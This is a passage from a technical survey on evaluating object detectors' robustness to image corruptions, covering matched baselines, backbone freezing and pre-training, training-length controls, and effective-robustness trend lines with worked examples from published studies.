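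How much freezing alone can change is clear from an experiment on infrared images. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025), in *WiSE-OD*, started from detectors trained on ordinary COCO photographs and adapted them to two infrared datasets. LLVIP contains surveillance images of pedestrians, and FLIR contains images from a camera on the front of a car. They never trained on corrupted images. For testing, they applied fourteen of the fifteen standard corruptions, leaving out glass blur because it is slow to compute, at severity 5 on LLVIP and severity 2 on FLIR. These are the AP50 scores of Faster R-CNN on LLVIP:

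| Adaptation to infrared | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.21 | 40.96 |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.68 | 56.40 |
| Backbone frozen, heads trained | 91.82 | 70.96 |
| Heads first, then everything | 92.18 | 70.02 |
| Average of no adaptation and full fine-tuning | 96.06 | 75.08 |

Freezing the backbone lowers a detector's score by 1.9 points on clean images and raises it by 14.6 points on corrupted ones. If the corruption-trained detector has a frozen backbone and the clean-trained baseline is fully fine-tuned, an evaluator could mistakenly attribute that whole gain to training on corrupted images.

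The gap between the two detectors varies widely across corruptions. Under contrast, full fine-tuning scores 0.00 and the frozen backbone scores 51.53. Under snow, the scores are 13.46 and 69.92. Full fine-tuning does better under pixelation, scoring 87.69 against 65.35 for the frozen backbone. Snow, contrast, fog and brightness together account for nearly 13 points of the 14.6-point average gap.

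Nor does freezing always help. These are the corrupted scores for all three detectors that Medeiros and colleagues tested:

| Detector | LLVIP, fully tuned | LLVIP, frozen | FLIR, fully tuned | FLIR, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.40 | 70.96 | 44.80 | 47.11 |
| FCOS | 61.17 | 63.91 | 41.07 | 38.92 |
| RetinaNet | 61.13 | 60.37 | 42.71 | 36.71 |

Freezing helps in three of the six cases and hurts in the other three, by as much as 6 points, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

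The method that Medeiros and colleagues propose averages two sets of weights, number by number:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{COCO}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{infrared}}$$

With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the averaged detector scores higher on corrupted images than the fully fine-tuned detector in all six cases. It needs no further training and runs at the same speed. For Faster R-CNN on LLVIP, it gains 18.7 points without training on any corrupted images. Two detectors with the same architecture and training images can therefore differ in robustness by more than most training on corrupted images improves it.

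Freezing the backbone helps with matching because both detectors can share its weights as well as its design. *DINOv3* (2025), a report on a family of pre-trained image backbones, shows that a detector with a frozen backbone can still perform well. Its detector trains only a small decoder on top of the backbone, and it set a new best result on COCO at the time. The developers first trained the decoder on Objects365, a larger detection dataset, because they considered COCO's 118,000 training images too few. A second detector could have the same backbone weights but lack the training on Objects365.

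### Pre-training

The backbone's pre-training affects a detector's scores on clean images as well as corrupted ones. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared Faster R-CNN detectors that started from different ResNet-50 weights. Adversarially pre-trained backbones generally led to higher AP than the ordinary backbone, and the best of them always did.

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, compared four backbones on corrupted images. Three were ResNet-50s with different ImageNet training: one ordinary, one using ANT, which trains on noise, and one using DeepAugment combined with AugMix. The fourth was Swin-T, a transformer of similar size trained without methods against corruption. They froze each backbone and trained a Mask R-CNN head on COCO. The table gives the percentage of its clean score that each detector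 lost under corruption, so lower is better.

| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Digital | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.1 | 44.0 | 21.2 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 | 39.3 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 16.4 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| Swin-T | 18.0 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 10.1 |

The three ResNet-50 detectors had the same head and were trained on the same COCO images, yet under noise one lost less than half as much accuracy as another. The detector training does not explain this difference, because all three were clean-trained at that stage.

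When Yamada and Otani trained the whole network instead of the head alone, both robust ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one, but Swin-T now lost the least. They suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite robustness stored in the weights, while robustness that comes from the architecture survives. That is plausible, but Swin networks usually also get longer ImageNet training with stronger augmentation than a standard ResNet-50, which may explain part of Swin-T's advantage. Yamada and Otani matched the two designs by size, at 25 and 28 million weights, which controls for capacity but not for these differences in training.

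The amount of pre-training can also change which network looks more robust. When both were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, the usual set of about 1.3 million photographs, Swin-Base lost a larger share of its segmentation score than the smaller Swin-Small. When both were pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-22k, Swin-Base lost the smaller share.

#### Stylised pre-training against stylised detector training

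Michaelis and colleagues tested whether images stylised with painted textures work better in pre-training or in the detector's own training. For the pre-training test, they fitted Faster R-CNN with backbones trained on ordinary ImageNet images, stylised ones or both, then trained every detector on ordinary photographs.

| Backbone's pre-training | VOC clean (AP50) | VOC corrupted | COCO clean (AP) | COCO corrupted |
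|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 45.7 | 31.8 | 15.5 |
| Stylised only | 75.1 | 48.2 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| Both | 78.0 | 50.6 | 31.1 | 16.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 79.0 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 16.2 |

Pre-training on both ordinary and stylised images gained 4.9 points on corrupted VOC images and 0.5 on COCO. Adding stylised images to the detector's own training data gained 7.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that training the detector directly on stylised images is better.

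They are probably right, but the two experiments don't form a matched comparison. The pre-training test used a Faster R-CNN without a feature pyramid, which is why its COCO baseline is 31.8 instead of 36.3, so comparing the final scores of 16.0 and 20.4 directly would be wrong. Measuring each gain against its own baseline is better, though the gain may also depend on whether the detector has a feature pyramid. The direct method also had the advantage of doubling the number of images used to train the detector, which stylised pre-training did not do.

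### Similar backbones in open-vocabulary detectors

The backbone alone predicts robustness surprisingly well, given all these possible differences. Pathak and colleagues grouped open-vocabulary detectors by backbone and found similar retention ratios within the groups, with 3 exceptions in 23. Three families use the large transformer Swin-L with different necks, heads and training data. Their ratios on COCO differed by at most 0.15 across all the degradations tested.

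The results for FIBER-B, one of the detectors, show what the ratio leaves out. Pathak and colleagues tested it as released and after further training on several datasets. LVIS has the same images as COCO but labels 1,203 classes. RefCOCO also uses COCO images, but its task is to find the one object that a phrase describes.

| Further training | Clean | Pixelated | Ratio | Turbulence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
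| None | 49.47 | 30.80 | 0.62 | 23.09 | 0.47 |
| COCO | 58.40 | 36.60 | 0.63 | 28.40 | 0.49 |
| LVIS | 50.70 | 31.70 | 0.63 | 25.19 | 0.50 |
| RefCOCO | 15.50 | 10.90 | 0.70 | 9.86 | 0.64 |

Under pixelation, the clean score varies almost fourfold, but the ratio ranges only from 0.62 to 0.70. Training history affected how much the detector found in clean images far more than the share of that performance it kept on pixelated ones. The RefCOCO version has the best ratio but by far the worst scores. Pathak and colleagues call such ratios "abnormally high" and attribute them to the low clean scores, which leave little room for a drop. The RefCOCO version's ratio is further from the others under turbulence, which simulates hot, shimmering air.

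The ratios of other models in the study are less stable. The Swin-L version of GLEE kept 0.82 of its clean score under pixelation after its first training stage and 0.69 after the second, although both scores rose (from 44.00 to 60.44 on clean images and from 36.17 to 41.88 on pixelated ones). The ratio for RegionCLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone rose from 0.35 to 0.55 after fine-tuning on clean COCO images. Combined stylised training raised Faster R-CNN's ratio on COCO-C by about 0.09. Differences in clean training can evidently change the ratio by more than that, so although a similar backbone is a good reason to expect roughly similar ratios, it is a poor substitute for a matched pair.

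Pathak and colleagues froze the image and text backbones of GLIP-T, another open-vocabulary detector, and trained only the network that combines their features, using driving photographs from BDD100K. AP50 on those photographs rose from 31.4 to 65.1. On COCO, AP fell from 46.6 to 3.8, even though the detectors before and after training had identical backbone weights.

### The amount of training

A common way to make a corruption-trained detector is to add a corrupted copy of every training image to the dataset. This doubles the size of the dataset and, if the number of epochs stays the same, the number of training steps.

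In Michaelis and colleagues' combined stylised training, the detector processed about 2.8 million pictures over twelve epochs on COCO, while the standard detector processed 1.4 million. Longer training may therefore explain part of the combined detector's gain.

The difference can be larger. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) trained a Faster R-CNN on 2,000 clear road photographs, then repeated the training with three artificial rain versions of each photograph alongside the original. The other settings stayed the same, but the second training set was four times as large. The paper reports that the clear-trained model had stopped improving after 30 epochs, which makes it less likely that more of the same images would have helped. Three extra copies with ordinary changes, such as different crops or colours, might still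 have helped.

The two detectors can also differ in how their saved versions were chosen. In that experiment, the researchers saved the version of the clean-trained model that scored best on 1,000 clear validation images. If a developer chooses the clean-trained version by its score on clear images and the corruption-trained version by its score on rainy images, the two are selected for different goals. Early stopping can also give two detectors different amounts of training, even with the same settings. Medeiros and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 200 epochs but stopped when the validation score no longer improved, typically after 10 to 20.

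A developer can avoid the doubling by replacing clean images with corrupted ones, as Pouladi and colleagues did in the drone-fog experiment, but the fog-trained detectors then see fewer clean images. This approach is useful for finding how best to use a fixed training budget. To measure what corrupted images contribute when the detector keeps all its clean ones, a developer can add them instead, with a suitable control.

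#### When equal settings are unfair

Using identical settings for both detectors can skew the comparison, because a value may suit one training set better than another. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) pre-trained detectors on synthetic fog and then fine-tuned them on real images. Synthetic fog hurt performance at the usual fine-tuning learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. The detectors did best at ten times that rate, gaining up to 1.2 points of AP over training on real images only, a benefit that a comparison at only the usual rate would have missed.

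In the same study, a dataset with several fog densities did about as well at 75% of full size as a full-size dataset with one density, so the mix of fog matters as well as the number of images. The fairest approach is to try the same small set of learning rates on both detectors, choose the best for each with the same validation rule, and publish all the results.

Restoration methods need matching too. A fog-trained detector has been trained on the kind of fog used in the test, while a downloaded dehazer usually hasn't. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with several fog densities, corrects for this by fine-tuning the dehazer DehazeFormer on its own pairs of clean and foggy images. In the foggy tests, the clean-trained YOLOv8m lost between 19 and 61% of its clean AP50, and training on fog brought detection back to the clean-trained reference. Fine-tuning the dehazer helped at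 every density, most in thick fog, but the fine-tuned dehazer still only matched a 2009 method that uses no training data, well below the fog-trained detector. The dehazer's unfamiliarity with the dataset therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage of training on fog in this test.

### Why the baseline needs to be retrained

Training only the new detector and copying the clean-trained scores from an earlier paper is risky, as results from Yang and colleagues, whose filter-selection method appears in earlier sections, show. They ran their own baselines with MMDetection, the same toolbox that Michaelis and colleagues had used. The table compares corrupted COCO scores for five detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

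| Detector | 2019 baseline | 2026 baseline | 2026 with the method | Gain over 2026 baseline | Apparent gain over 2019 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.2 | 17.5 | 18.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 18.7 | 18.0 | 18.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 20.1 | 18.9 | 19.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 20.7 | 19.3 | 19.9 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| RetinaNet | 17.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

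The method improves all five detectors when compared with its own baselines, but none when compared with the 2019 figures. Its own baselines score 0.7 to 1.4 points lower than the 2019 figures on corrupted images, although their clean scores are about the same or higher. The cause could be a change in the training recipe, the pre-trained weights or the corruption software, and two runs of the same recipe also differ by chance. This difference is larger than the method's effect, and only a baseline trained and tested alongside the new detector removes it.

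### Choosing the clean reference

Evaluators also need to decide which clean-trained model to use as the baseline when measuring how much robustness training reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines this choice for adversarially trained image classifiers. Papers on such models usually report accuracy on clean images and on images altered to cause mistakes, but not the accuracy an ordinary classifier would achieve. Bunzel took the clean accuracy of 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard and separately subtracted several reference scores for ordinary classifiers from each.

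For the 30 ImageNet models, whose clean accuracy averages 73.12%, the tables give these results:

| Ordinary reference | Reference accuracy | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on the leaderboard | 91.00 | −17.88 |
| Best model up to the same year | 91.00 (median) | −17.76 |
| Median model on the leaderboard | 82.60 | −9.48 |
| Same architecture | 83.12 (median) | −8.52 |

(Some figure captions in the paper give other reference values, such as 93.58% for ImageNet, which is higher than the best model in the tables.)

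The gap of 17.88 points is relevant to a company that could buy any classifier and wants to know how much clean accuracy it gives up by choosing a robust one. This gap includes the effect of better architectures and larger training sets, so it is a poor measure of the effect of adversarial training itself. The gap to the median, 9.48 points, compares the robust models with a typical leaderboard entry, but it depends on which models people submitted, and those range from 38.1 to 91.0%. The same-architecture gap of 8.52 points comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to the training method, and is less than half the first figure.

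The same-architecture reference still isn't a full match. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published models, choosing those trained with PyTorch's original recipe even where a newer one existed. A better recipe would raise the reference accuracy and widen the gap to the robust models. One robust model beats its reference by 0.39 points, which may reflect a difference in recipe.

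On other datasets, the exact architecture often had no published score. Bunzel found direct matches for 90 of the 186 models, used a related architecture for 94 and had no match for two. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the mean gap is 17.47 points including the substitutes and 13.96 with direct matches only. The second figure covers only 10 of the 38 models, so the difference reflects a different selection of models as well as better matching.

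These numbers come from classification and deliberate attacks, so they don't predict how much accuracy a detector loses when it is trained on fog or noise. But the choice of reference affects the measured loss for detectors too. YOLOv8s with Yang and colleagues' method scores 45.0 on clean COCO images. That is 1.1 points below the same detector without the method, which estimates the loss caused by the method. It is also 15.1 points below the largest RF-DETR, mostly because YOLOv8s is an older, smaller detector.

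### A two-by-two design with a control

The basic matched experiment trains one detector on clean images and another on clean and corrupted images, then tests both on each kind of image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) does this for drone detectors. It compares a model trained on clear images with one trained on clear and foggy images, keeps the architecture, schedule and other settings fixed, and tests both on the same scenes at ten fog strengths.

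Two details of that study are worth copying. The fog program is deterministic, so both detectors can be tested on exactly the same pixels. Each clear video also stays in the same split (training, validation or test) as all its foggy versions. If a foggy copy of a test scene slipped into training, the fog-trained detector could learn the scene itself and score too high.

When the corrupted images come on top of the clean ones, the design needs a third detector, trained on clean images for as long as the corruption-trained one. The six scores are then:

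| Training | Clean test | Corrupted test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, usual length | $a$ | $b$ |
| Clean, extended | $c$ | $d$ |
| Clean and corrupted | $e$ | $f$ |

Most papers report $f - b$ as the gain. With the extra detector, the evaluator can split it:

$$f - b = (f - d) + (d - b)$$

The effect of longer training alone is $d - b$, and the effect of the corrupted images at equal training is $f - d$. Their effect on clean images is $e - c$. For combined stylised training on COCO, $b$ is 18.2 and $f$ is 20.4, but Michaelis and colleagues report no clean-trained detector with the longer training. If such a detector had scored 18.9 on corrupted images, longer training would account for 0.7 of the 2.2-point gain and the stylised images for 1.5.

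The control should copy the corruption-trained detector's whole training schedule. Michaelis and colleagues' standard COCO detector trains for twelve epochs, with the learning rate cut after the eighth and eleventh. Its control would train for 24 epochs on the clean images, with cuts after the sixteenth and twenty-second, so that both detectors take the same number of steps at each learning rate. Each second pass over a clean image should have its own random flip or other standard augmentation, as the corruption-trained detector's extra copies do. The control may still overfit, because it trains on each photograph more often in its original form. The table should include both clean-trained detectors so that readers can check for this. If $c$ is lower than $a$, the longer training did harm, and the evaluator should also compare the corruption-trained detector with the usual-length one.

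## Measuring robustness against a trend across many clean-trained detectors

A matched pair requires training at least two detectors, which is rarely practical for someone comparing finished models from different laboratories. These models usually have different clean scores, and neither the drop nor the retention ratio fully corrects for that. The evaluator can instead use many clean-trained models as the reference. They plot the clean and shifted scores of these models, fit a trend and measure how far a new model lies above or below it. Taori and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, call this distance effective robustness.

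### How the calculation works

In the example quoted earlier, one model falls from 80% to 75% and the other from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models with 80% clean accuracy usually reach 66% on the shifted images, and those with 90% usually reach 77% (the 66% and 77% are invented), the first model has an effective robustness of +9 points and the second −1.

In general, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

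$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts from the clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to standard models only, meaning networks trained on the usual ImageNet set without any method aimed at robustness. They had 78 of these. Before fitting, they converted each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. On this scale, a step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, counts nearly four times as much as a step from 50% to 55%. The trend is a straight line on the logit scale, and they converted its predictions back to percentages.

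The method works best when ordinary models lie close to the line. They did so almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set (r² of 1.00, where 1 means perfect prediction), and less well on one set of video frames (r² of 0.83). Accuracy on corrupted images can be harder to predict. VGG-13 and GoogLeNet, two ordinary networks, have nearly the same clean accuracy (69.9% and 69.8%) but average 28.5% and 38.8% on corrupted images, so no single line can fit both.

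A trend can also change slope, as it does on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it, while for more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore needed two lines to fit the trend, one for models below ResNet-50's accuracy and one for models above it.

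Effective robustness can rise even when a training method lowers both scores, so Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the gain over the clean-trained parent. Their results for classifiers trained on stylised ImageNet pictures show why both are needed:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Average on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 |
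| ResNet-50 | stylised only | 60.2 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-50 | stylised and ordinary | 74.6 | 47.9 |
| Small ShuffleNet | ordinary | 60.6 | 23.6 |

The stylised-only network scores 15.8 points higher on corrupted images than an ordinary network with about the same clean accuracy, but 2.2 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50, so it is not a good replacement for a ResNet-50. A network trained on both stylised and ordinary images scores higher on corrupted images than both the ordinary ResNet-50 and an ordinary network with similar clean accuracy.

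### COCO-O

In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to object detection. They searched the internet for combinations of terms such as "cartoon" and "dog" and collected 6,782 pictures, with 26,624 labelled boxes in COCO's 80 classes. The pictures cover six kinds of natural shift: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts such as toys and origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They show new scenes, whereas COCO-C contains degraded copies of COCO's photographs.

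They tested more than 100 detectors and fitted the trend to 11 classic ones, which gave a slope of 0.45. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

The fit uses the AP scores directly, without the logit conversion. Two of the detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, have the same ResNet-50 backbone. DETR is an early detector that uses a transformer to predict the whole set of boxes at once.

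| Detector | Clean AP | COCO-O AP | Predicted by the trend | Effective robustness | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | 16.8 | −0.4 | 43.9% |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 18.9 | −1.8 | 40.7% |

The published values are −0.41 and −1.82, and recomputing them from the rounded scores gives −0.43 and −1.80. DETR scores 0.7 points higher than the other detector on the shifted images, but it lies further below the trend because its clean score is 4.6 points higher. Someone choosing a detector for such images would compare the scores on them, while a researcher asking whether DETR's design improves robustness would compare the distances from the trend.

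DETR's low effective robustness is based on an average over six kinds of picture, so it is poor evidence of how DETR would perform on outdoor cameras in fog or snow. In bad weather, DETR scores 30.0 against 25.1 for Faster R-CNN and keeps more of its clean score (71% against 67%). It falls behind on sketches, cartoons and handicrafts.

Mao and colleagues also tested three training methods meant to make detectors more robust. Two of them train on images altered to cause mistakes: Det-AdvProp mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, and RobustDet to resist deliberate attacks.

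| Detector and method | Change in clean AP | Change in COCO-O AP | Effective robustness without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, stylised training | −0.7 | +4.0 | −0.41 | +4.12 |
| EfficientDet-D1, Det-AdvProp | +0.6 | +0.9 | +3.86 | +4.56 |
| SSD, RobustDet | −11.0 | −5.0 | −0.18 | −0.28 |

With RobustDet, SSD scores 5.0 points lower on the shifted images, but its effective robustness hardly changes because its clean score falls too. Faster R-CNN with stylised training and EfficientDet with Det-AdvProp, at the top of the table, have similar effective robustness (4.12 and 4.56 points), and only a comparison with their clean-trained parents shows that the reasons differ. Faster R-CNN was slightly below the trend without stylised training, so its whole advantage comes from that training, whereas EfficientDet already had 3.86 points without Det-AdvProp.

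The SSD rows may use a different kind of score from the others, since SSD's clean score is 42.0 here but 29.5 in the paper's main list. A slope fitted to one kind of score may not fit another.

### A trend without an intercept

A straight line normally has a slope and an intercept, the value it predicts when the clean score is zero. The published COCO-O formula has only a slope, so its line passes through the origin. Writing $P$ for the clean score and $r$ for the retention ratio, the formula becomes

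$$\mathrm{ER} = P\,(r - 0.45)$$

The result is positive when a detector keeps more than 45% of its clean score and negative when it keeps less, so its sign adds no information beyond the retention ratio. Its size also depends on the clean score. If two detectors each keep 50%, one with a clean score of 40 gets +2 and one with a clean score of 60 gets +3. A detector that never finds anything gets exactly 0, which is better than the result for Faster R-CNN or DETR.

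Refitting the line shows how much the missing intercept matters. Mao and colleagues list twelve detectors that have a ResNet-50 backbone and no extra training data, with clean scores from 36.5 to 44.5. An ordinary least-squares fit to these twelve gives

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} \approx 5.1 + 0.31 \times \mathrm{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

Against this line, Faster R-CNN has an effective robustness of −0.5 and DETR −1.2, so DETR is still worse, but by a smaller margin. The fit is loose, with an r² of 0.63, and detectors typically fall about 0.7 points above or below the line. Faster R-CNN's shortfall is within that range, but DETR's is nearly twice the typical distance. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an evaluator publishes effective robustness without the scatter.

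### How the choice of trend changes the result

On COCO-C, the choice of reference detectors can decide which training method looks best. The following worked example is not a published result, but it uses the scores of Michaelis and colleagues for their two stylised Faster R-CNN detectors on COCO. The detector trained only on stylised images scores 21.5 on clean images and 14.1 on corrupted ones. The combined detector, trained on both ordinary and stylised images, scores 34.6 on clean images and 20.4 on corrupted ones.

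One possible trend runs through Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (36.3 clean, 18.2 corrupted) and Faster R-CNN with the larger ResNeXt-101 (41.3 and 23.4). It describes what happens when the backbone improves. Its slope is 5.2 / 5.0 = 1.04, so for a clean score of 21.5 it predicts

$$18.2 - 1.04 \times (36.3 - 21.5) = 2.8$$

The stylised-only detector's 14.1 is 11.3 points higher, which would be a spectacular gain.

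Another trend runs through Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN (40.4 and 20.1), both with ResNet-50. It describes the effect of improving the head and has a slope of only 0.46. It predicts 11.3 for the same detector, leaving an effective robustness of 2.8. The table also gives the logit version of each trend and a least-squares line through all nine clean-trained detectors in the earlier backbone and head comparison.

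| Trend | Stylised only: predicted | Stylised only: effective robustness | Combined: predicted | Combined: effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better backbone, straight line | 2.8 | +11.3 | 16.4 | +4.0 |
| Better backbone, logit scale | 6.9 | +7.2 | 16.6 | +3.8 |
| All nine detectors, straight line | 3.2 | +10.9 | 16.2 | +4.2 |
| Better head, straight line | 11.3 | +2.8 | 17.4 | +3.0 |
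| Better head, logit scale | 11.7 | +2.4 | 17.4 | +3.0 |

The combined detector gets 3.0 to 4.2 points, depending on which of the five trends the evaluator uses. The stylised-only detector gets 2.4 to 11.3, ranking above the combined detector on three trends and below it on two. Stylised-only training lowered the corrupted score by 4.1 points, but this drop can't be seen from any of the five results.

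The unstable figures come from extrapolation. The nine reference detectors have clean scores between 35.6 and 50.6, so the combined detector lies just outside their range, but the stylised-only detector lies 14 points below it. At that distance, a small difference in slope makes a large difference to the prediction. The steep straight line also can't hold much further down, because it predicts an impossible negative AP below a clean score of 18.8. As the line through all nine shows, using more detectors doesn't help if their clean scores are all in the same range.

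A better remedy is to train ordinary reference detectors with lower clean scores. Taori and colleagues trained classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the ImageNetV2 trend. An evaluator could train the standard Faster R-CNN on smaller and smaller subsets of COCO until its clean score is near 21.5, then run it on COCO-C. The classifier result may not hold for detectors and synthetic corruptions, but a real detector with a clean score of 21.5 is still a safer reference than a trend line extrapolated by 14 points.

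### Models with different pre-training data

Measuring robustness against a trend also assumes that the clean test images are equally similar to every model's training data. That was reasonable when nearly all classifiers were trained on ImageNet, but it is less reasonable for models trained on web images and captions, such as the CLIP family, which looked far more robust than the ImageNet trend predicted.

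Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the cause of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained CLIP-style models on these image-text pairs. The models roughly followed the trend of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions was not enough to make them robust. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's advantage came from its more varied training images.

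Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that much of this advantage comes from the choice of clean test. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned web pictures. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but switching to a clean test drawn from YFCC mostly reversed the result on the same shifted images. A model scores lower on a clean test that differs from its training data, so the trend predicts a lower shifted score, which the model can beat more easily.

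Their solution is to use two clean tests, one for each source of training data. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the prediction becomes a plane instead of a line:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

For models trained on LAION, another web collection, the average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 when the predictions used two clean tests instead of one. The predictions also became much better, with r² for the LAION comparison rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of objects.

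However, LAION models that Shi and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and then averaged with their earlier weights kept 4.68 points of their 8.29-point gain. Medeiros and colleagues adapted this technique for infrared detectors. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the remaining gain, because it is unclear what counts as an averaged model's training data.

Detectors have the same problem. These three from the COCO-O study have nearly equal clean scores:

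| Detector | Extra training data | Clean AP | COCO-O AP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B | no | 51.9 | 25.5 | +2.18 |
| YOLOX-X | no | 51.1 | 30.3 | +7.26 |
| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.89 |

GLIP-L is an open-vocabulary detector pre-trained on a very large set of image-text pairs. If its training data resembles COCO's photographs less than the other two detectors' data does, its clean score understates its ability and the trend predicts too low a COCO-O score. That can explain only part of the gap. With a slope of 0.45, GLIP-L would need a clean score of 107 for the trend to predict its actual COCO-O score of 48.0, and the maximum is 100. A likelier explanation, which Mao and colleagues raise, is that very large training sets may already include pictures like those in COCO-O. Cartoons and sketches would then be a seen condition for GLIP-L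 but an unseen one for YOLOX-X.

How the backbone is pre-trained also affects effective robustness, even without web data. Mao and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone from several pre-trained starting points, without any robustness training. Effective robustness was −1.9 with a self-supervised method called SwAV, −0.41 with ordinary ImageNet training and +1.20 with the larger ImageNet-21K.

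Fitting a plane for detectors would require many models. Shi and colleagues used 107 for the LAION comparison alone, 56 of them trained on mixtures of the two sources. The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, which companies often keep private. A less demanding option is to fit the trend only to detectors with the same kind of pre-training as the one under test, and to give no figure when there are too few of them.

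### Whether newer detectors follow a trend

The largest relevant comparison is *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), whose detection half, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors from Faster R-CNN to the open-vocabulary MM Grounding DINO. It rates each detector by its lowest AP under any of 23 corruptions at severity 3. Fifteen are the standard corruptions and eight are newer ones, most of which account for scene depth.

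Clean AP correlates strongly with this worst-case AP, so detectors that are more accurate on clean images generally do better on corrupted ones. Measuring effective robustness also requires detectors with equal clean scores to have similar corrupted scores, and the study found some clear exceptions. DINO, DDQ-DETR and Co-DETR, three successors of DETR, do relatively well on corrupted images with large backbones such as Swin-L, but very poorly with ResNet-50, even though their clean scores are still decent. Transformer backbones also clearly beat convolutional ones on corrupted images, although their clean scores are only slightly better (ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, is an exception). With a single trend line, detectors with transformer backbones would therefore tend to show extra robustness however they were trained.

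The worst-case score is also an awkward basis for a trend. Nearly every detector fails on two kinds of motion blur and a fog effect, all among the newer corruptions, so all the scores are very low and can't differ much.

The same paper reports that segmentation networks with a high average score on synthetic corruptions also do well on ACDC's real fog, rain, snow and night scenes, and concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions. But both scores depend partly on general accuracy, so a more accurate network tends to do better on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed that influence by comparing effective robustness on corrupted images with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and found a correlation of only 0.24. The tasks and test images differ, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that a method that improves robustness to synthetic corruption will help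 as much on real images.

A newer detector can also test the two COCO-C trends from the worked example. Yang and colleagues list the standard YOLOv8s at 46.1 on clean images and 25.5 on corrupted ones. It has had no robustness training, so a stable trend should predict its corrupted score. The backbone line predicts 28.4, which gives YOLOv8s an effective robustness of −2.9, and the head line predicts 22.7, which gives it +2.8. Yang and colleagues' baselines scored about a point lower on corrupted images than the 2019 figures, which is too little to close the 5.7-point gap between the predictions. Both errors are also larger than the 1.5 points that Yang and colleagues' training method added to the same detector.

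## Averaging over corruptions, severity levels and random variation

On COCO-C, the drop, the retention ratio and the distance from a trend all depend on the corrupted score, which is an average of 75 AP values. Two detectors with nearly the same average can still behave very differently under particular corruptions.

3D detectors, which self-driving cars use to place boxes around objects in space, can have similar average scores but differ widely on individual corruptions. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) corrupted the laser scans and camera images of the KITTI driving dataset. PV-RCNN, which uses only the laser scans, averages 72.6 AP on the corrupted data, and Focals Conv, which also uses the camera, averages 71.9. In fog, however, PV-RCNN scores 79.5 and Focals Conv 44.6. When Gaussian noise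 displaces the laser points, Focals Conv scores 82.1 and PV-RCNN 65.1.

### Mean corruption error and its reference model

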